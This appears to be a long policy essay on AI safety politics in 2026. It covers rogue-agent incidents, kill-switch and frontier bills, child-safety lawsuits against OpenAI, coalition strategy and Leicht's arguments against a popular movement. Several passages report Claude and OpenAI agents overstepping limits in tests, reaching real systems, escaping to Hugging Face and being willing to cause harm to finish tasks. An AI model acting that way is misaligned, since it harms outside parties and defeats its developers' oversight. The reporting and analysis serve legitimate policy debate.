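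Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had discounted good evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

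After these incidents, it is no longer speculative that AI agents will ignore limits on their work or cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. Anthropic also changed its first explanation in less than two months, which gives legislators a reason to want outside investigators.

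None of the incidents came close to causing extinction. The agents were trying to pass tests, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide what they were doing. The models also lacked the safeguards included in the released versions. A sceptic can accept all the findings and conclude that companies need better-isolated test environments. Predicting a permanent loss of human control from this reckless cheating still requires an argument about what more capable systems would do.

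American legislators responded quickly, though mostly with bills. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI model in certain emergencies. The bill appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafting had probably started earlier. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, had signed the extinction statement three years before. In his case, the incident seems to have given him an audience for a belief he already held. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reported that two House members, one from each party, followed with a bill on security standards for AI agents.

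Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and create a federal department to approve systems before release (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. It had little chance of passing a Republican Congress, and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight even from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

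At a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed making companies pay for damage caused by their agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The senators were divided over the objection that slowing down might give China the lead, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). A better track record does not answer that objection, because a senator can believe METR's report and still fear a Chinese lead more.

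Britain's statements on AI went further than its laws. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach.

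Eleven weeks later Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self reports that Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. He still did not endorse a ban.

It is difficult to say whose warnings persuaded Burnham. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before May 2026, while Keir Starmer was still in office. In the days before his statement, Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and he had the institute's letter. He had also just learned that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which is a case of people misusing AI rather than of AI escaping control. Two of the people he consulted were chief executives of AI companies, whose warnings some critics distrust, but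 he also had advice from a government institute that does not sell AI models.

### Allies and extremists

Politicians also look at who else has signed. ControlAI's supporters include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Both sponsored an amendment in March 2026 that would have let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, helped lead the push for regulation. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported the campaign's warning that superintelligence could be "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". That comparison is easier to accept from someone who has been responsible for nuclear weapons than from a campaigner.

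Advocates have less control over who supports them from outside the organisation. In April 2026 an attacker targeted Altman's home. Such violence could discredit peaceful advocates or make them look more reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, meaning the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates.

Research on climate protest mostly finds that radical groups increase support for moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran experiments in which people read about fictional groups campaigning on climate change or animal rights. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but radical demands alone did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less extreme in comparison with the radical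 one, and readers identified with it more.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which took no part in the disruption. This was a correlation, so something else may have affected both awareness and support.

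These findings do not transfer easily to an attack on someone's home. Blocking a motorway is disruptive, but it is much less extreme than trying to hurt a particular person. Both studies also measured public opinion, whereas an official deciding whether to meet a campaigner may worry about security or embarrassment. The contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth could point to its different tactics. An AI safety group could do the same, but opponents may blame the attack on the belief it shares with the extremists, that AI companies are putting everyone's life at risk.

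The extinction agenda is more exposed to this accusation than the others, because someone who believes everyone will die may conclude that any means are justified. A campaign for age checks on chatbots gives people much less reason to think that. Advocates can reply that only governments can stop a worldwide race and that violence against one executive would not slow it. An organisation that works only with officials can choose who speaks for it, which is harder for the popular movement that Leicht opposes.

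British politicians kept supporting the cause after April. ControlAI reported 125 supporters in early May, and in September dozens of parliamentarians backed an outright ban, a stronger demand than the original statement made. The July break-ins may have hidden some damage from the attack, but any such damage did not stop former ministers from signing the letter.

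## Child safety as a route to rules for all advanced AI

American lawmakers who hesitate over warnings of extinction have acted quickly on chatbots and children. Some safety advocates therefore hope that child safety will lead to rules for all advanced AI. A law written for children could itself restrain dangerous models, for example by requiring tests before release. Even if it didn't, it could give legislators the confidence or the allies to pass a broader law. Reading the bills is a good way to check the first possibility, but checking the second requires looking at what lawmakers and state attorneys general did next.

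### How chatbots and children became the leading issue

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

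Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their 16-year-old son from turning to his family. Three weeks later, Adam's father and Garcia testified at a Senate hearing led by Josh Hawley. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies the same month. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes a letter that 44 state attorneys general had already sent to 12 AI companies. The letter cited internal documents in which Meta allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight.

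In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht gives one reason these cases moved politicians when others did not. A company can often suggest that an adult misused its product, but few people hold a child responsible. Polls support him. According to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, 90 per cent of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth. Children also ranked second among themes in Seismic's message test.

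States could also act on child safety under laws they already had. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rely on consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. New Mexico had used the same approach against Meta and won $942 million. A separate settlement over children's use of Meta's platforms could cost the company up to $18 billion.

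Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although President Trump has resisted more oversight of AI. The group is smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, but 42 states are also investigating OpenAI.

### What the bills require

California's Assembly Bill 1064, as introduced in early 2025, would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk and required developers to put their products through a safety audit. The narrower version that passed that September dropped both provisions. It instead barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner, if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or hold sexual conversations.

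Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had lobbied for the bill, told Transformer that he preferred the original to the "watered-down" final text. The audits in the original may also have made it easier to accept, because they let a company show that its product is safe. A year later, Newsom signed Adam's Law, which requires audits.

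On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. The law also lets injured users sue.

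Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot providers to verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Senators have since proposed alternatives, including a June bill on children's safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or interacting romantically with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

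Congress has found it easier to agree that children need protection online than to agree on legislation. In June 2026 the House passed a package of online safety bills for children by a large majority. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers still had to settle their differences. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states making their own rules in the meantime.

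### What each measure would do about a dangerous model

These bills combine two kinds of rule. A narrow fix covers one group of users or one product feature, while a general developer duty applies to AI developers whatever the harm. The table shows whether seven common measures would help against two dangers that worry people who fear catastrophe. In the first, an adult asks a released model for help making a pathogen. In the second, a model breaks out of its developer's systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

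| Measure | Type | An adult seeks help with a pathogen | A model breaks out during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Narrow fix | No effect, since an adult passes the check | No effect |
| Parental controls | Narrow fix | No effect | No effect |
| Bans on companion features | Narrow fix | No effect, since the underlying model stays the same | No effect |
| Safety tests before release | Narrow if they cover only risks to children; general if they cover all severe harms | General tests could delay or stop the release | Too late, unless the duty starts during development |
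| Outside audits | Narrow or general, depending on what auditors may examine | Could expose weak safeguards | Could find an insecure test environment in advance |
| Incident reports | General if the severity of the event triggers a report | Could alert other developers to an attempt | Could alert officials once the developer notices |
| Product liability | General | Gives the developer a reason to prevent harm, but pays only afterwards | Lets an outside victim sue, again afterwards |

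The first three measures may protect children, but they would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A ban on companion features comes closest to helping, because a model that can win a teenager's trust might also manipulate the adults who are meant to supervise the model. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that adults are "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion". However, if the rule applies only to minors, a company can switch the feature off for teenagers without making the model any less persuasive.

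Tests before release look more promising. Weiss compares AI products to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling, and thinks that testing AI for harm in this way would benefit everyone, not only children. But Adam's Law covers companion chatbots, so a company could show that its product responds well to a suicidal teenager without anyone checking whether the same model can find flaws in a bank's software. Testers would need different skills for that, and probably security clearance for some of the work on weapons.

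The July break-in happened during a test, which exposes another gap. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) objected that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, and had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated. The agent got out through a software vulnerability. A law that only required more tests might have created more opportunities for such break-ins. To prevent them, legislators would have to regulate how companies handle models before release, and they have no reason to do that in a bill about children's products.

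Incident reporting depends just as much on definitions. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they refer users to crisis services. Those reports would not cover the hacking of a company. California already had a better law for that. Two weeks before he signed SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. So the state passed its main frontier law without the help of a child-safety campaign.

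Liability covers the widest range of harms, and nobody has to list them in advance. But it is limited against existential risk, because no court might be left to make the company pay. Even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and a developer has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. The consumer-protection claims in the eight state suits depend largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, so a company that openly warned customers about a dangerous model would be harder to sue.

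### Whether narrow fixes use up the demand for rules

The indirect claim is that a first law, even a weak one, makes a stronger one easier to pass. Leicht argues the opposite. He wrote soon after the Raines sued, when OpenAI had promised parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages. His argument has three parts:

1. Narrow fixes fail. Children lie about their age or talk their parents into giving them an adult account, and some move to worse services. When Britain began enforcing its Online Safety Act, downloads of software that hides a user's location soared.
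2. They shift blame. Once a company has the required controls, it can answer the next tragedy by saying that the child got round them or the parents failed to use them.
3. They end the pressure. Legislators can say they have dealt with the problem, and the public stops hearing about cases that might have led to a broader debate.

He would use the attention to set rules for how any highly persuasive AI may treat its users. He leans towards having the state set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them, although he admits he doesn't know exactly what the final policy should be. He recommends this approach more for near-term harms than for long-term risks, so even this broader solution would leave much of the extinction agenda to other laws.

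The first part of his argument has held up fairly well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Two months later, Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that Common Sense Media had found flaws in the product's safeguards and wanted OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. Some form of age-based protection may still work, but a large company with a strong incentive to get it right had not yet done so.

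OpenAI wrote in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for safe access "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves". Yet when Florida sued the company that month, its defence, as quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, relied on age prediction, protective default settings and tools for parents. The company may then argue to a jury that a family did not use those tools. To rule out that argument in advance, more than 100 campaign groups declared in July that companies, not parents, should be responsible for child safety, according to Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026).

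California is evidence against the third part of Leicht's prediction, that narrow laws would satisfy legislators. The year after passing SB 243, the state's legislators passed a stronger bill, Adam's Law. Pressure over children lasted longer than Leicht feared and produced tougher rules for children's products. But Adam's Law still covers only companion chatbots, and the pressure has not led to rules for frontier models. Leicht's prediction can't be tested at the federal level until Congress passes a law.

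Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Such laws might place conflicting demands on companies and leave some serious dangers uncovered. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies, with risks to children as one part.

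A Senate draft from September 2026 came closer to that. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, a step many child-safety groups oppose. The patchwork of state laws therefore has some value for advocates, because companies that dislike dealing with it have a reason to accept a federal law.

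Weiss thinks campaigners can pursue both narrow and general rules. Common Sense Media strongly supports age checks, which he calls "the linchpin" of most regulation for children, and it also wants audits. He adds that the focus on children got people in AI policy talking about safety, "as opposed to just, how do we win the race against China".

Young people's own organisations have campaigned on more than child safety. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists one such group's top goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and promoting design that helps its users. The first goal isn't specific to children. These campaigners treat child safety and frontier rules as goals in their own right, because they expect to live with the consequences of both.

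### The objection that child-safety campaigns do harm

Some people in the AI safety community think their colleagues should stay away from this cause. They believe that most child-safety activism does a great deal of harm, and that the activists agree with them about AI only by coincidence. Age checks may be one example of the harm they have in mind. To keep children out, a service has to check everyone, so adults may have to give up their privacy to ask a chatbot a question. Leicht makes a similar point about Britain, where enforcement led to disputes over privacy and free access to the internet. Newsom raised another possible harm in his veto message, that teenagers would lose access to useful tools.

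Advocates who support a bill share responsibility for these effects, even if their aim was to regulate frontier models. Some of the movement's demands, such as keeping Google's Gemini away from children under 13, have no plausible connection to catastrophe.

The best reply is that child-safety campaigners are among the few groups that have got companies to restrict what their AI systems will do and to enforce the restrictions. Developers tend to police image generation more strictly than text, probably in part because of pressure over sexual images of children. Their success is a reason to learn from the campaigners and work with them on audits or liability, but not to support every bill they propose. The objection is much stronger against age checks than against outside audits, which take nothing away from users.

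### From teenagers to rogue agents

The best evidence for the indirect claim comes from the courts. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida asked in June 2026 for limits on OpenAI's use of minors' data, an end to claims that ChatGPT was safe, and findings that the company had breached its duty of care and created a public nuisance. Adam Raine's death was one of the state's main examples.

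On September 28 Florida filed a motion in the same case to stop OpenAI from continuing development without "third-party approved safety guardrails". The state cited the Hugging Face break-in and attempts to access government servers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida also quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board and who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". With this motion, a suit about children and other vulnerable users came to seek one of the strictest controls on frontier AI that any American state has requested.

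Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, did the same. She joined the letter about sexual conversations with children in 2025. A year later she led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The October suits followed, accusing OpenAI of both hurting children and creating rogue agents. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

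Child-safety organisations have also taken up risks from frontier AI. In November, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, joined the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says the suit aims to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with agents that escaped from OpenAI, then discusses a false police report and an Australian health database.

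It is less clear that child safety caused any of this. Florida made no such demand in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and Hashim and Irwin also attribute the backlash against the industry to the rogue AI incidents. The same officials might have acted without an earlier interest in chatbots. The nonprofits started a new case in November without needing an existing one about children. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, two years before the GUARD Act, so child safety did not persuade them to regulate it.

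Child safety seems to have given the states a head start. Florida already had a case before a judge when the incidents became public, and Bird's office had been dealing with AI companies for a year. The argument about loss of control came from people who had spent years warning about it, including some inside OpenAI. In Florida, the child safety lawsuit was already under way when concerns about loss of control gave the state a reason to ask for more, which would have been difficult with either agenda alone.

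The states have only made requests so far. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that users who came to harm were already in crisis. An order to stop building self-improving models would also bind only OpenAI, while its competitors could continue. A case against OpenAI could end like Meta's, in which Meta settled by agreeing to pay and to add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. If OpenAI offers similar terms, the attorneys general will have to decide whether to accept them and drop the demand about self-improving models.

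## Alliances with groups that have other reasons to regulate AI

A grieving parent and a researcher who expects human extinction can both want outside auditors at OpenAI, for different reasons. Shared demands like this let safety advocates ally with unions, churches and parents' groups, which have far more members than safety groups do. The risk is coalition capture, in which members with other priorities take over a broad alliance's demands from its founders. Capture is easy to see when a joint platform drops extinction, but harder to see when allies' objections lead safety advocates to turn down a law they would otherwise have accepted.

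### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

Researchers proposed such alliances well before AI became an election issue. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, from "futurists", who want to focus on radically transformative AI. He thought it mattered more whether people develop AI for its effects on society or for its intellectual interest. Presentists and futurists who cared about AI's effects on society could, he suggested, work together to get more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, find technical ways to make any AI more beneficial, and improve policy for all AI.

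Baum expected cooperation to work best where the two groups' interests already coincide, because neither group then has to give anything up. He added that it would often be wise to emphasise near-term AI, since researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. That advice suits a futurist only if the resulting policy covers both kinds of AI, and most of the chatbot bills do not.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to treat privacy and algorithmic bias as unconnected to the risks of broadly superhuman AI. If they are right, cooperation should be easiest where the link is close. For example, a method for working out why a model made a decision could expose bias in a hiring tool and deception in a more capable system. Cooperation should be harder on data centres' water use, which has no comparable link to superintelligence.

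In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate on selected policy projects that benefit both sides, without settling their other differences. They borrowed the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about the principles behind it, as judges do when they reach the same verdict for different reasons. They regarded such an agreement as a stopgap, and saw a risk that it would be too vague.

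These papers are mainly about researchers, who can leave a joint project when it stops being useful to them. Political allies find it harder to leave, and almost any bill contains something that one of them dislikes. Allies who only want to stop a bill have an easier task because they don't have to agree on what should replace it.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The opponents of this moratorium had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wanted to protect the states' powers, and Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium among President Trump's supporters. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children online and about her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices.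 She negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay, Leicht attributes the moratorium's failure to popular opposition that Bannon and Blackburn channelled. Senators believed this opposition was genuine, he writes, and the moratorium's supporters had no good response. He thinks PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. Leicht was arguing against a popular safety movement, so he had a reason to play down PauseAI's part. His comparison also leaves out the professional safety groups that had joined the alliance. But Blackburn and the governors had their own reasons to object, and nobody needed to persuade them that AI could cause extinction. Safety groups probably helped but weren't the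 main reason the moratorium failed.

The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium had little chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

The alliance's only demand was that Congress leave states free to regulate AI. Although this demand did not concern extinction, safety advocates benefited from the result. California's SB 53 became law that September and New York's RAISE Act in December, and a ten-year moratorium would probably have made both unenforceable.

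### The Great American AI Act

A year later Congress again considered overriding state laws, this time in exchange for federal requirements on AI developers. On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

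The frameworks would also have to cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. That risk is close to what people who fear extinction worry about, and the chatbot laws don't cover it. *US Federal*, a guide by Samp, Tobey and colleagues for clients of the law firm DLA Piper, also lists mandatory outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

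In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", saying it would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, arguing that states had done far more for Americans on child safety and consumer protection.

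Other opponents cared less about catastrophe. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

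ARI had already started advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". It launched the advertisements a few days before the sponsors published the text, which excuses some of the silence on safety that Leicht complained of. But ARI had also publicly committed itself to opposing preemption before anyone could weigh the published terms.

The sponsors then revised the draft for seven weeks, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. King welcomed the bill, but ARI was more critical in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Their accounts show that the sponsors made concessions on some points and withdrew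 them on others.

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on the development of AI models | New rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Checks on the largest developers | Outside audits every six months | Licensed outside organisations judge every six months whether safety practices are adequate |
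| Whistleblowers | Protected | No channel for reporting violations |

The strictest checks apply to companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. A licensed organisation must judge whether their safety plans are good enough, while smaller frontier developers need only show that they follow their own plans. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

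Many of the draft's critics preferred the new bill, the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written". *What They're Saying*, a press release in which Lori Trahan's office collected favourable comments, quotes him calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, the youth-led group formerly called Encode Justice, thought it "meaningfully better", and Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass.

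The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them appears to be the FRONTIER Act, since it would require audits, transparency and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. If Congress doesn't pass the act before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

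### Whether allies decided the safety groups' position

Leicht gives two explanations for why the safety groups refused the June draft. One is that they expected a better offer later, as AI became a bigger political issue and states passed more laws. The other, the only one that would count as capture, is that the 2025 alliance kept them from accepting. Child-safety groups, unions and populists had helped to defeat the moratorium, and most of them would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk alone.

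The revised bill fits the first explanation well. Critics helped to get narrower preemption and stronger audits by rejecting the draft. Representative Scott Peters, who had supported the draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society with improving it, according to Capitol Releases. The break-in at Hugging Face may also have helped, because it gave the sponsors a reason to strengthen the bill that was unrelated to lobbying.

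Bullock's initial judgment that the draft was harmful is also evidence against capture, because he then praised a bill that still overrode some state laws. Evidently someone who wanted rules for frontier AI could reject the June terms on their merits.

ARI warned that courts might apply the July bill's preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, which matters more to its allies than to people who fear extinction. But a group concerned only with catastrophe could have made two of its other objections. ARI objected that the override would begin immediately while the new system of outside checks would take years to set up, which could leave the most dangerous models with less oversight in the meantime. It also did not want AI companies to decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model justified the danger.

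The alliance probably limited what safety groups could say in favour of the June draft, but there is little evidence that they replaced their own aims with their allies'. A clearer test would be a bill that safety experts support almost unanimously but unions or child-safety groups still oppose because of preemption. If ARI sided with its allies against such a bill, Leicht's second explanation would look much stronger.

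Although the bill improved, Leicht asks what a politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance about privacy or jobs would learn from the advertisements against Trahan. That politician might decide that proposing a compromise is not worth the trouble, and nobody would know that a bill had been lost.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

ARI can change its position after a few meetings. Leicht thinks a popular movement would find this much harder, and in his September 2025 essay he urged funders not to build one.

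He begins by arguing that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by progress on that demand. A change of demand can therefore feel like betrayal. But AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. A movement formed to stop development at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model above a certain amount of training computation, would already have been out of date when he wrote. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because deaths on the road are easy to count. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to justify a similar change to their members, since nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of extinction.

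This makes it more likely that other causes would take over a safety movement. The movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies, and those causes are easier to explain and turn into slogans. As safety leaders ran out of suitable things for members to do, members would work on the other causes instead. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with popular rules that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

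Leicht also fears that a movement would damage existing support. If 5,000 people call Congress, politicians care mainly about what the calls suggest about millions of other voters. If opponents can show that a foundation paid to organise the callers, the calls lose much of their value as evidence. He says this would have weakened the campaign against the moratorium, and that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went.

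The point about fixed demands is less convincing for a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't depend on any particular model or amount of computation. Experts don't always avoid the problem either. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could raise but not lower. King, who supports the bill, points out that better algorithms could let a company build an equally capable model with less computation and so escape the rules.

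His worry about a takeover is harder to answer. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that staying out is riskier. He said Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and organised groups will shape the result. If the safety community does not take part in ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". He also thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence without allies. He sees lost jobs and harmed children as symptoms of the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, the control of a dangerous technology by a few unaccountable investors and executives.

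John Sherman, a former television producer who warns the public about extinction, makes a similar argument based on the movement's weakness. He told Transformer that safety groups are "islands" and need "an ocean" to connect them. He would recruit ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, because people there would listen to them more readily than to outsiders from the technology world.

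McCoy is right that Congress is unlikely to protect a group that nobody represents. But his argument shows only that safety advocates need to take part in the negotiations, and they could do so and still lose. His view that the problem is unaccountable billionaires might even make this more likely, because breaking up their companies or taxing them would then look like a solution, even though a smaller or publicly owned company could also lose control of an AI system.

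The FRONTIER Act provides some evidence for each side. The bill focuses on catastrophic risk even though protests about extinction have been tiny, which supports Leicht's faith in experts. But opposition from state legislators and public interest groups also helped produce a bill that he liked better than the draft. None of this required the kind of mass movement he warned about, so his prediction of a takeover remains largely untested.

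### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The alliance behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agreed on a full list of principles before it had a bill to debate. According to the Future of Life Institute, members wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. It appeared on March 4, 2026. Dawn reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project and that Bannon was among its supporters.

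The third of the declaration's 33 principles is a ban on superintelligence. As in the statement of October 2025, the ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Other principles require off-switches and forbid AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration therefore includes nearly everything that people who fear extinction might have asked for.

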